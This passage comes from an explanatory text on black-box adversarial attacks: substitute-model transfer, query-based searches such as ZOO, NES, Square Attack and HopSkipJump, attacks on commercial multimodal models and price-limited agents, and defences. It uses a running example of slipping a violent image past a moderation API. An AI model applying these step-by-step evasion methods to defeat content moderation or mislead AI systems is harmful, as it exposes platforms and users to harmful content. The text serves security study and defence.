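The substitutes didn't have to be accurate. The substitute behind the 84.24% result recognised only 81.20% of the test digits, and the one trained on hand-drawn digits recognised 67.00%. In a similar experiment with traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71.42%. Papernot and colleagues conclude that architecture also matters little, although success rates against a target they trained themselves ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across architectures. The lowest rates came from substitutes without convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016),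 a follow-up with the same lead author, reports that neural networks and logistic regression can both serve as substitutes for every type of classifier studied except decision trees.

Papernot and colleagues also investigated why adversarial examples transfer. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so two models with the same signs would produce the same adversarial example. They compared the target's signs with those of each substitute and found that they agreed far more often than by chance, mostly in the middle of the image, where the digit is. This fits Demontis and colleagues' later result about alignment.

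### Copying as a step towards an integrity violation

Training a substitute on the target's answers is itself an attack on confidentiality, which Papernot and McDaniel's survey defines as an attempt to expose a model's structure, parameters or training data. A competitor who copies the moderation company's classifier to avoid paying for it needs to do nothing more. An attacker on integrity uses the copy to prepare a further attack, which violates integrity when the API passes a violent picture.

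The substitute can be much cruder than the copy a competitor would need. Suya and colleagues explain that it only has to share the target's weaknesses, which is easier than agreeing with the target on every input. Papernot and colleagues compare their attack with an earlier one that took 108,200 label queries to recover the exact parameters of a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. Their own attack needed 2,000 queries to train substitutes with over 100,000 parameters, though with no guarantee that the substitutes were accurate.

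The attacker can also use one substitute to prepare any number of pictures. If the moderation company notices the 6,400 queries and closes the account a week later, the attacker still has the substitute and can prepare new pictures on it without sending any more queries. The company would have to change its own model to make the substitute less useful, perhaps by quite a lot, since adversarial examples transfer between models that differ.

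An attacker who downloads a public model to use as the substitute takes nothing from the company, so this method doesn't breach confidentiality, and measures against copying the company's model don't affect it.

### Public models and ensembles

Attacks on commercial multimodal models, which accept both images and text, now usually use public models as substitutes. Most use versions of CLIP, a family of models that represent pictures and captions as lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption have similar lists. The attacker alters a source picture until CLIP represents it much like a different picture, the target. The attack succeeds if the commercial model then describes the altered picture as if it were the target.

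*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with a method called M-Attack. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested M-Attack on newer models and compared it with a new method. Both methods used the same three CLIP models and *ε* = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and neither queried the commercial models while preparing the pictures.

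| Commercial model | M-Attack (2025) | Nie and colleagues' method (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |

Across ten commercial models, the new method averaged 77.1%. M-Attack's rates are far below the 90% reported for it in 2025, but the models differ and the scoring rules may too, so the drop doesn't show that commercial models have become more robust. The table's two columns are comparable, and they suggest that a low transfer rate can reflect a weak attack as much as a robust model. A provider that had tested only M-Attack on GPT-5.4 would have estimated the risk at less than half the newer method's success rate.

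According to Nie and colleagues, earlier methods fit the altered picture too closely to the substitute's final layer. Their method also uses several preceding layers and favours changes that work about equally well on all three substitutes. This is consistent with Demontis and colleagues' third factor, since a change that depends on the quirks of one model is less likely to transfer.

Ensembles help for much the same reason. In Nie and colleagues' tests on six of the commercial models, attacks prepared on one or two CLIP models had average success rates between 60.0% and 74.9%, depending on the CLIP models used. Three models gave 81.4%, and a fourth raised it only to 82.2%. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks AI agents that have to respect price limits, shows a steeper rise at the start. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 13% or 16% of the time with a single substitute, 41% with both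 together, and 45% with four. These numbers are rounded and only descriptive, but in both papers most of the benefit comes from the first two or three models.

Success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. With *ε* = 8 instead of 16, the average success rate of Nie and colleagues' method on the six models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. They count an attack as successful if a language model gives a similarity score above 0.5 to the commercial model's captions for the altered picture and the target picture. A different threshold would give a different rate.

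Letting a model reason longer doesn't seem to make it more robust. Nie and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with a high level of it. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* also found reasoning models no more robust than the corresponding ordinary ones. It suggests that this may be because the reasoning happens only in text, so a model that has already misread the picture reasons from a wrong description.

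### Where transfer is weak

Targeted errors transfer less easily than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to move the picture out of its correct class, which many directions will do, while a targeted attack needs the substitute and the target to agree on where the chosen class lies. In the MetaMind experiment, the untargeted attack gave little control over the resulting label. As Papernot and colleagues raised *ε*, the model classified most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s, whatever they had been before. This wouldn't help an attacker who needed a specific label, such as "7" or "acceptable".

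Some of this weakness comes from how researchers test, since Suya and colleagues found that several targeted attacks improve a lot when they run for longer. The 2026 results on multimodal models are high even though that attack is also targeted. Its target is the general content of a picture, which a caption can match roughly, while a targeted attack on a classifier succeeds only if the model returns the exact label the attacker chose.

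Transfer also works less well when the attacker's data differ from the target's. Suya and colleagues note that removing the overlap between the two can significantly reduce the success rate, though they don't say by how much. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where the attacker doesn't know what data the target learned from or how far its classes match the substitute's. For the moderation API, a public model might have a class for "weapon" but none for "violent", and the attacker would have to guess how one maps onto the other.

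Most published transfer attacks avoid this problem. Suya and colleagues found in their survey that by far the most studied setting gives the substitute data from the same source as the target's. They found no transfer attacks that assume plenty of data from a somewhat different source, although they consider that case the most relevant in practice. Demontis and colleagues' attacker could not query the target but had data from the same collection as the target's. Their result that most classifiers are open to attack without queries therefore depends on the attacker finding similar data.

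Querying the target makes up for part of the mismatch, because the target then supplies the labels. That is probably why Papernot and colleagues' attack did only about 5.5 percentage points worse with hand-drawn digits than with real MNIST images. An attacker on the moderation API could collect street photographs from anywhere and learn the company's rules for "violent" from the API's answers.

A target is also harder to fool when its internals differ from the substitute's. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* includes a preliminary test on image encoders, the parts of multimodal models that turn a picture into numbers. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, but only 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, two encoders outside the CLIP family. A provider that builds on a well-known public encoder therefore makes attacks easier.

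### Defences against transfer

Some defences stop a white-box attack but fail against one prepared on a substitute model. Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation, which trains a network so that its gradients near the training examples become very small. The fast gradient sign method relies on these gradients, so it works poorly when an attacker applies it directly to the defended model. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them with an undefended substitute. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, a provider can't assume that a defence that works against a white-box attack will also work against an attacker who knows less.

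Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, gave mixed results. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on examples with *ε* = 0.15 and attacked it with *ε* = 0.3, the direct attack succeeded 10.12% of the time and the attack through a substitute 38.54%. The direct attack did worse despite using more information about the model, which is a sign of gradient masking. When they trained the classifier with *ε* = 0.3, both rates fell to around 1%. Raising the attack's *ε* to 0.4 increased the rates to 29.56% for the direct attack and 10.30% for the attack through a substitute, so the protection weakened when the perturbations were larger than those used in training.

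Demontis and colleagues' first factor suggests that a provider could also train a simpler model to make the target's gradients smaller. Simpler targets were less vulnerable in their experiments, but simplifying a model too much makes it worse at its ordinary task.

Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) propose *PubDef*, a defence against attacks prepared on substitutes that anyone can download. They train the model to resist these attacks and aim to lose almost no accuracy on ordinary inputs. They argue that these are the most feasible attacks that existing system-level defences can't prevent. This seems right for an attacker who makes a single submission, since the provider has no series of queries to notice. The defence targets only some black-box attacks, so a provider that uses it still needs to test against substitutes trained on its own model's answers, and against public models released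 after it trained the defence.

### Combining a substitute with queries

A transfer attack that fails can still be useful to an attacker who has queries left. Suya and colleagues use the term "hybrid" for attacks that combine a substitute with queries to the target. In some, the substitute provides a better starting picture for the queries or suggests which changes to try. In others, the attacker uses the queries to improve the substitute, for example by training it further on the target's outputs or by giving more weight to the models in an ensemble that most resemble the target.

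Using substitutes can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Suya and colleagues compared three attacks on a target that returned full scores, with four substitutes available. The Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, used no substitute and needed 2,317 queries on average. An existing hybrid called ODS-RGF needed 1,242 and succeeded in 97.7% of cases. The third attack, a simple hybrid built by Suya and colleagues, first submits examples prepared on the substitutes and runs the Square Attack only on those that fail. Both this hybrid and the Square Attack succeeded every time, but the hybrid needed an average of only 117 queries. At the moderation company's prices, this lowers the average cost of an attack from about $2.32 to 12 cents.

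Such an average can combine very different cases. Suppose 95% of the examples transfer on the first try and the other 5% need 2,317 queries each. The average is then about 117, but almost no attack uses close to 117 queries. A provider that watches for long series of similar queries might notice the 5%, but would see only one query from each of the rest.

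## Attacks that search by repeated queries

An attacker whose transferred picture fails, or who has no useful substitute, can search for an adversarial example on the target itself, using each answer to choose the next alteration. If the API returns scores, each answer shows how far the attacker still has to go. Let *F*ₖ(*x*′) be the score for class *k* when the input is *x*′, and let *t* be the class the attacker wants. A simple loss is

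*L*(*x*′) = max *F*ₖ(*x*′) − *F*ₜ(*x*′), with the maximum over all classes *k* other than *t*

For the photograph of the street fight, the loss starts at 0.91 − 0.06 = 0.85. Once it falls below zero, "acceptable" has the highest score and the picture passes. In a score-based attack, the attacker tries to lower this loss while keeping the picture within the perturbation budget.

If the API returns only a label, the attacker can see whether the loss is below zero but not whether a small change has lowered it. Decision-based attacks avoid this problem by starting on the other side of the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with the wanted label from all others. The attacker takes a picture that already gets the wanted label, such as a beach scene, and changes it to look more like the street fight while keeping that label.

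### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient that the API hides. The simplest way is to raise one value of the picture slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two losses:

*ĝ*ᵢ = (*L*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *L*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)) / 2*h*

Here *h* is a small number and *e*ᵢ is 1 at value *i* and 0 everywhere else. This finite-difference estimate takes two queries per value, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, needs 301,056 queries for one full gradient. At the moderation company's prices, each gradient costs about $301, and the attacker may need hundreds.

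*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made this approach practical to try on large image classifiers. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which means optimising a function using only its values. At each step, the attack picks 128 input coordinates, uses 256 queries to estimate the gradient for those coordinates rather than the full gradient, and changes only them.

The attack also searches a smaller space. For pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, it looks for a change of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the picture, which reduces the unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. If that fails, it can move to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, concentrating on the regions where the earlier changes were largest.

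The loss in ZOO uses the logarithms of the scores. Well-trained networks often give one class nearly all the confidence, so the score of the class the attacker wants may be tiny. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.00002 would barely change a loss computed from the scores themselves, but because the score doubles, its logarithm changes as much as it would in a rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

On Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 pictures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues stopped each attempt after 1,500 steps, which allows up to 384,000 queries. They tried the targeted version on a single picture, which they chose because it was hard. The network recognised it as a bagel with 97.0% confidence, and the attack had to change the label to "grand piano". It first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million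 queries, when "grand piano" became the top label with a score of just over 0.6%. A service that only returns labels above 50% confidence, as Amazon's does by default, would have returned no label for the altered picture.

In targeted attacks on MNIST's small images of digits, ZOO succeeded 98.9% of the time, while the best attack through a trained substitute model succeeded 26.74% of the time. The substitute attack needed far fewer queries, though.

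Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost further by changing all the values at once. They use natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that adds random noise to the picture and checks how the score responds. Let *P*(*x*) be the score for the wanted class. The estimate of its gradient is

*ĝ* = (1 / *σn*) · ∑ *δ*ᵢ · *P*(*x* + *σδ*ᵢ), summed over *i* = 1 to *n*

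Each *δ*ᵢ is an image of random noise drawn from a normal distribution, and *σ* sets its strength. The noise comes in pairs, *δ* and −*δ*. If adding *δ* gives a higher score than subtracting it, the pair moves the estimate towards *δ* in proportion to the difference. This is in effect a finite-difference estimate along random directions instead of single values.

With *n* = 50, the attacker gets an estimate from 50 queries instead of half a million. For a picture with 268,203 values, an estimate from 25 pairs of noise is very rough, and its cosine with the true gradient is typically about √(25 / 268,203), or 0.01. But the estimates point the right way on average, so many small steps still make progress. After each estimate, the attacker moves every value a little in the direction that should raise the wanted score, keeping it within *ε* of the original. White-box attackers use the same procedure,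 called projected gradient descent (PGD), with the true gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this attack on Inception-v3 with 1,000 pictures, each assigned a random target class. They set *ε* to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and needed a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 estimates.

These experiments ran on networks that the researchers could download, so they don't show the effect of rounding when an attacker submits ordinary image files. ZOO changes each value by *h* = 0.0001, about a fortieth of one brightness level, and the NES noise has a typical size of a quarter of a level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so rounding would erase most of these changes. An attacker on the moderation API would have to use larger changes and accept a less accurate estimate.

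### Random search

The attacker can also do without a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which makes a random change, keeps it if the loss falls, and otherwise discards it. Each attempt costs one query. Their attack with the ℓ∞ budget works like this:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly raising or lowering every colour by the full *ε*.
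2. Choose a square at a random position.
3. For each of the three colours, shift the whole square to either *ε* above or *ε* below the original picture.
4. Query the model, and keep the new square if the loss is lower.
5. Repeat from step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the squares start at about 50 pixels a side and shrink to 3 if the attack uses all 10,000 of its queries.

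Most of the attack's efficiency comes from its choice of changes. Successful adversarial examples in ℓ∞ usually change almost every value by the maximum, so the attack considers only pictures changed this way. Squares suit convolutional networks because each filter looks at a small square patch, and a compact square completely fills more of these patches than scattered pixels do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with the same number of scattered pixels, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the median from 11 queries to 26.

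These untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, used *ε* = 0.05 and all succeeded within 10,000 queries. Against a third network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures.

Targeted attacks are much harder. On Inception-v3, the median number of queries rose from 24 for any wrong label to 2,859 for a particular one. Andriushchenko and colleagues also had to switch to a loss that takes all the class scores into account. With 1,000 classes, the strongest competitor to the target class keeps changing during the search, and they suspect that changes made against one competitor undo those made against another.

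The success rate also depends on the choice of distance. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, the targeted attack failed on 33.5% of pictures even with 60,000 queries, while the ℓ∞ version never failed. An ℓ2 budget is shared between all the values in the picture, so the attack must remove a change in one place before making a larger one elsewhere. Suya and colleagues find that gradient-free methods generally work better when the budget is fixed, especially in ℓ∞, whereas methods that estimate gradients are better at minimizing the change.

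Random search can even beat an attacker who has the model's parameters. Andriushchenko and colleagues used changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 2.5 to attack an MNIST model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. White-box PGD, run from 100 starting points, reduced the model's accuracy to 36.0%. Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 2.4% with at most 10,000 queries per digit. Gradient masking explains the difference, because it hinders PGD but not Square Attack, which uses no gradients. A tester with full access to a model should therefore run query attacks as well.

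### Searching with labels alone

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective decision-based attack on large image classifiers. The attack starts from an input to which the model already assigns a label the attacker wants. If any wrong label will do, random noise usually works. If the attacker wants a specific label, they start from an image of that class.

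The attack then takes a random walk. Each step first moves sideways, keeping the same distance from the original picture, and then slightly towards it. If the model still gives a label the attacker wants, the attacker keeps the new picture. Otherwise, the attacker goes back to the previous one. The attack also adjusts its step sizes. Close up, a smooth boundary looks flat, so about half of the sideways moves should keep the label. If far fewer do, the attack takes smaller steps.

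The Boundary Attack's results are close to those of white-box attacks. Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with two strong gradient attacks on ResNet-50. Its median squared ℓ2 change was less than half of Carlini and Wagner's and about a third larger than DeepFool's. Brendel and colleagues also used the attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities.

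The Boundary Attack needs only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an uploaded picture appears on the photo-sharing site. Its main problem is that it needs too many queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes it as impractical for real applications for this reason, and points out that it wastes information by discarding every failed step.

The HopSkipJump attack uses the queries that fail to produce the label the attacker wants. The function *φ*(*x*′) equals 1 if the model gives *x*′ that label and −1 if it doesn't. The attack repeats three stages.

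The attacker starts with the original picture, which the API labels "violent", and one that the API accepts, then uses binary search to find the boundary between them. The label of a half-and-half blend shows which half of the line between the pictures contains a boundary crossing. Each further query halves the remaining interval, so after ten queries it is 1/1,024 of its starting length. If the two pictures differ by 100 brightness levels at every value, ten queries locate the boundary to within a tenth of a level.

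**Estimate a direction.** At the boundary point *x*ₜ, the attacker tries *B* small random changes *u*₁ to *u*_B, all scaled to the same size *δ*, and computes

*ĝ* = (1 / *B*) · ∑ *φ*(*x*ₜ + *δu*_b) · *u*_b, summed over *b* = 1 to *B*

The attack averages the changes, counting those that keep the wanted label as positive and those that lose it as negative, so the average points away from the boundary, into the region the attacker wants. This resembles the NES estimate but uses labels instead of scores. It works only near the boundary, because elsewhere all the changes get the same label and their average is noise. The first stage therefore has to locate the boundary more precisely than *δ*. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the expected direction approaches the true gradient as *δ* shrinks.

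The attacker takes a step in this direction, starting with a long one and shortening it until the model returns a label the attacker wants. The attacker then bisects again between that point and the original picture to find a new boundary point, which is usually closer to the original than the last one.

Most of HopSkipJump's queries belong to its second stage and don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them all at once. With the Boundary Attack, the attacker has to wait for each answer before sending the next query. In comparisons reviewed by *Back in Black* (2021), HopSkipJump also succeeded more often than the Boundary Attack and found smaller changes.

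Later methods are designed to use fewer queries to locate the boundary. *ADBA* (2024) compares two candidate directions by testing both at the same estimated distance, instead of finding the exact boundary along each. If only one of them fools the model, that direction reaches the boundary at a shorter distance. On six ImageNet networks, *ADBA* reports better results than four earlier decision-based attacks.

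### Three kinds of restricted access

Ilyas and colleagues argued that black-box experiments had assumed too much access, usually giving the attacker scores for every class and as many queries as needed, which few real services offer. They defined three more restrictive settings. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees all the scores but has a fixed number of queries. The NES attack with a median of 11,550 queries was run in this setting.

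In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees only the top-*k* scores. If the target class isn't among them, an attack that starts from the original image gets no feedback. Ilyas and colleagues instead start from an image of the target class, as the Boundary Attack does. They limit how far the image may be from the original, and gradually tighten that limit from 0.5 to 0.05. Whenever the target class is about to drop out of the top *k*, they use NES to raise its score again. They tested the hardest case, *k* = 1, where the attacker sees only the top class and its score. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time with a median of 49,624 queries.

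In the label-only setting, the API returns a ranked list of labels without scores, or just one label. Ilyas and colleagues create a substitute score by adding slight random noise to the picture 50 times and counting how often it still gets the wanted label. A picture deep inside the wanted region nearly always keeps the label, while one near the edge often loses it, so the count shows which way to move. They then run the partial-information attack with this score. It succeeded on 90% of pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is about 54 times the previous median, close to the 50-fold increase expected from using 50 queries per score.

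This ratio is specific to one method, so it doesn't measure how much protection a provider gets from hiding scores. HopSkipJump gets its direction from single labels, without making 50 queries each time. Suya and colleagues adapted full-score techniques to top-k scores and improved on earlier attacks in that setting, but label-only attacks still did better. An attacker who sees top-k scores can always ignore them and use only the labels, so this result reflects a lack of research rather than a safer interface.

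Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a real service, Google Cloud Vision. Google had trained the model itself and published no list of its labels, whereas Papernot and colleagues had used their own data to train the Google-hosted digit classifier in their experiments. Cloud Vision returned a varying number of labels for each picture, with confidence values that weren't probabilities.

The original photograph showed skiers, and Cloud Vision gave it labels such as "skiing". The partial-information attack started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like the skiers but got the label "dog" with 91% confidence. "Dog like mammal" came second with 87%, and "snow" third with 84%. The perturbation budget was *ε* = 0.1, twice that of the laboratory tests.

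This demonstration was important because it showed that a targeted attack can work without knowledge of the classes or the meaning of the scores. But Ilyas and colleagues present only one picture, so the test doesn't show how often such an attack succeeds, and they don't state how many queries it took. The test also involved general image labels, whereas Google's moderation service now rates each category using only five likelihood words.

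### What the query counts mean

The table lists results against Inception-v3 on ImageNet. All the ℓ∞ budgets use the scale from 0 to 1.

| Method and goal | Feedback needed | Perturbation budget | Median queries | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, untargeted | Full scores | No fixed limit, average ℓ2 change of 1.20 | Not reported (up to 384,000 allowed) | 88.9% | Chen, Zhang and colleagues |
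| NES, targeted | Full scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 11,550 | 99.2% | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Partial information, targeted | Top label and its score | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 49,624 | 93.6% | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Label-only, targeted | Top label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 2,700,000 | 90% | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Square Attack, untargeted | Full scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 24 | 99.7% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack, targeted | Full scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 2,859 | 100% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |

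The ZOO row isn't comparable with any other, because that attack minimises an ℓ2 distance and has no median query count. The untargeted Square Attack also can't be compared with the targeted attacks, because its easier goal accounts for most of the almost 500-fold difference between its 24 queries and the 11,550 for NES.

The two targeted attacks with full scores, NES and Square Attack, are a fairer comparison. Both used 1,000 pictures, random target classes and the same budget, and Square Attack needed about a quarter as many queries. The three results from Ilyas and colleagues are also comparable with each other, although the label-only figure comes from only 100 pictures. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump aren't in the table because they keep reducing the distance to the original picture for as long as the attacker continues, so their success rate depends on the distance and the number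 of queries at which the tester stops.

At the moderation company's prices, the median NES attack would cost $11.55 and the median label-only attack $2,700. The label-only attack's 2.7 million queries would also take 25 hours at 1,800 requests a minute, the rate that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright say Google's vision API allowed in 2019.

These query counts are rough guides for the running example. The ImageNet attacks had to make the model output one randomly chosen class out of 1,000, often one unrelated to the picture. The moderation API has four classes, and many pictures are near the line between "violent" and "acceptable", so an attack on it might need fewer queries, but the API's rounding and image processing could slow the search.

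A more recent attack suggests that there's still room for improvement, though less than there was between ZOO and Square Attack. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) proposes a score-based attack called RIBA, which trains a very small network to predict from the answers so far how well a change will work. The attacker uses this predictor to improve the next change 120 times before querying the target again. Square Attack doesn't use the results from rejected squares to choose later ones.

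Krone and colleagues ran both attacks on the same pictures, without a target class:

| Target | Square Attack, median (average) queries | RIBA, median (average) queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, *ε* = 8/255 | 67 (147) | 50 (107) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, *ε* = 0.05 | 31 (221) | 66 (239) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, *ε* = 0.05 | 102 (204) | 79 (311) |

Both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of the pictures in every case. RIBA is clearly better only on ResNet-18, the model Krone and colleagues used to tune its settings. On ViT-B/16, which is a transformer rather than a convolutional network like the other two, RIBA has a lower median query count than Square Attack but a higher average, so a minority of pictures took it far more queries than the rest. Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's stripes work less well on transformers because Andriushchenko and colleagues designed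 them for convolutional networks. Square Attack's higher median on ViT-B/16 fits that explanation, but one transformer is little evidence.

RIBA does better than Square Attack on difficult pictures. For the 5% of pictures that were hardest for each attack on Inception-v3, RIBA's median was 1,484 queries, against 2,442 for Square Attack. These cases matter more than the overall median to a provider that wants to notice an attack before it succeeds, because an attack that ends after 31 queries leaves little time to notice it.

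The attacker can also send RIBA's queries in batches. Against ResNet-18, an attack needed 107 queries on average when it sent them one at a time, but only 13 rounds when it sent 64 per round, for a total of up to 832 queries. Batching suits an attacker who is short of time, but not one who pays per query or fears detection.

### Where search slows down or fails

Adversarial training makes the search much harder. Krone and colleagues tried RIBA on a CIFAR-10 model from the top of a public robustness ranking, using the perturbation budget it was trained for. The attack succeeded on only 18 of 100 pictures, even with 10,000 queries for each. PGD, with full access to the gradients, also succeeded on 18%. In this case the difficulty seems to come from the model itself, since access to its gradients didn't raise the success rate.

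Some models switch off random parts of the network for each query, so the same picture gets slightly different scores each time. If a small change to one pixel value moves a score by 0.00001 and the randomness moves it by about 0.001, the attacker would have to average around 10,000 repeats of each query to reduce the noise to the size of the effect. Brendel and colleagues consider this an easy way to obstruct attacks that estimate gradients from scores. They expect label-only attacks to cope better, because a small random shift rarely changes the label. That advantage is probably smaller for HopSkipJump, because most of its queries are very close to the decision boundary, where the label changes most easily. Providers can also add noise to the scores deliberately, but this defence has its own drawbacks.

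A search also gets stuck where the scores are flat. Brendel and colleagues note that some forms of robust training create a plateau around each training picture, where small changes have no visible effect and every finite-difference estimate is zero. Rounding the scores has the same effect. The initial score for "grand piano" in the ZOO experiment was 0.0006%, which an API that reports two decimal places would return as 0.00, and taking the logarithm can't recover the missing digits. Classifiers made of decision trees are flat almost everywhere, because their output changes only when an input crosses a threshold. Suya and colleagues point out that estimating gradients makes no sense for these models, but gradient-free attacks can still work. Square Attack changes whole squares by the full budget, which may be enough to escape a plateau, and decision-based attacks don't use the scores.

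Small changes can break some kinds of input. A program may no longer run after a few random bytes are changed, whereas an image is still an image whatever the attacker does to its pixels. Bisection fails on programs because a half-and-half blend of a harmful program and a harmless one isn't a program. Ilyas and colleagues describe an earlier attack on detectors of malicious PDF files that avoided this problem with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a group of candidates and keeps the best. The attack started from a malicious file and searched for variants that the detector accepted and that were still harmful.

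A query-based attack on a malware detector has to query the detector with each candidate file and also test whether the file still works. The attacker can run the second test privately, so it doesn't appear in the query count, but it may take much longer than the query. Attacks that alter network traffic face similar limits, because packets have to follow the protocol, many of their fields accept only certain whole numbers, and the attacker controls only one side of the conversation. An attacker may be able to add padding or delays, but can't freely change the part that carries out the attack. Query counts from image experiments are therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to evade a malware or intrusion detector.

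## How many queries an attack needs

Query counts from experiments describe one attack on one model, and a better attack can make them obsolete, as Square Attack did to the counts for NES. Providers would prefer a lower bound, which is a number of queries that every attack needs, including attacks not yet invented. An upper bound reassures them less, because it shows that some attack always succeeds within a given number of queries. Researchers have proved bounds of both kinds, mostly for models far simpler than Inception-v3.

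### The cheapest input that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, study an attacker who wants the cheapest input that a classifier will pass. The attacker has an ideal input *z*, such as the spam message that makes the best sales pitch, and loses something with every change to it:

*a*(*x*) = ∑ *c*ᵢ · |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ|, summed over all *n* features

A feature is anything the classifier measures, such as how often a word occurs, and *c*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. For example, removing the product's name from a sales pitch would have a higher cost than removing most other words. The attacker knows the features, has one input that the classifier blocks and one that it allows, and can ask for the label of any other input.

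Lowd and Meek call a set of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if a single method finds the lowest-cost passing input for every classifier in the set with polynomially many queries. With *n* features, the number of queries may grow as *n*² or another fixed power of *n*, but may not double with each extra feature. It may also grow polynomially with the length of the classifier's description and of the two starting inputs. If the method only guarantees a cost within a factor *k* of the lowest possible, the set is *k*-learnable.

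Many spam filters are linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and block the input if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features are continuous, an attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as they like, say within 1%, with polynomially many queries. The attack goes like this:

1. Start from the blocked input and change its features one at a time to match the passed input. The feature that flips the answer must have some weight.
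2. Adjust that feature by binary search to find an input very close to the threshold.
3. Measure how far each other feature has to move to flip the answer, which gives its weight relative to the first.
4. Go back to the ideal input and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the classifier passes it.

If each feature is either present or absent, as words are in many filters, the attacker can't always learn the weights. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the answer is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the ideal spam. The attacker starts with the changes that turn the ideal spam into the passed message, and keeps removing changes or replacing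 two with one as long as the filter passes the result.

Some classifiers resist this kind of attacker. Suppose a filter has 100 yes-or-no features and passes only two messages, and the attacker knows one but would prefer the other. The attacker can find the preferred message only by guessing among about 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, a number that grows exponentially with the number of features. But a filter that passes only two messages is useless, and the attacker already has a message that gets through.

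Lowd and Meek also tested the attack on two linear spam filters, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or disguise words from a list, at a cost of one per word. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list:

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
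| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The median number of words changed was within 17% of the minimum possible, and no run exceeded the minimum by more than 50%, although the theoretical limit is 100%. An attacker who uses only the short list changes a few more words but needs at least 90% fewer queries. The table leaves out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker found no single word that flipped the answer. The query counts are higher than necessary because Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to minimise queries.

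### Classifiers with a convex class

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends these results to any classifier in which one of the two classes is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both classes of a linear classifier are convex, and so is the normal class of an anomaly detector that passes everything inside a sphere and blocks the rest.

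Suppose the blocked class is convex and the cost is ℓ1, the weighted sum of absolute changes that Lowd and Meek use. All inputs up to a given cost form a diamond around the ideal input. With *D* features, the diamond has 2*D* corners, each of which changes a single feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, convexity means that it blocks the whole diamond. If it passes a corner, the attacker has found a lower-cost input that passes. The attacker can therefore binary-search for the lowest cost, querying the corners of one diamond at each step.

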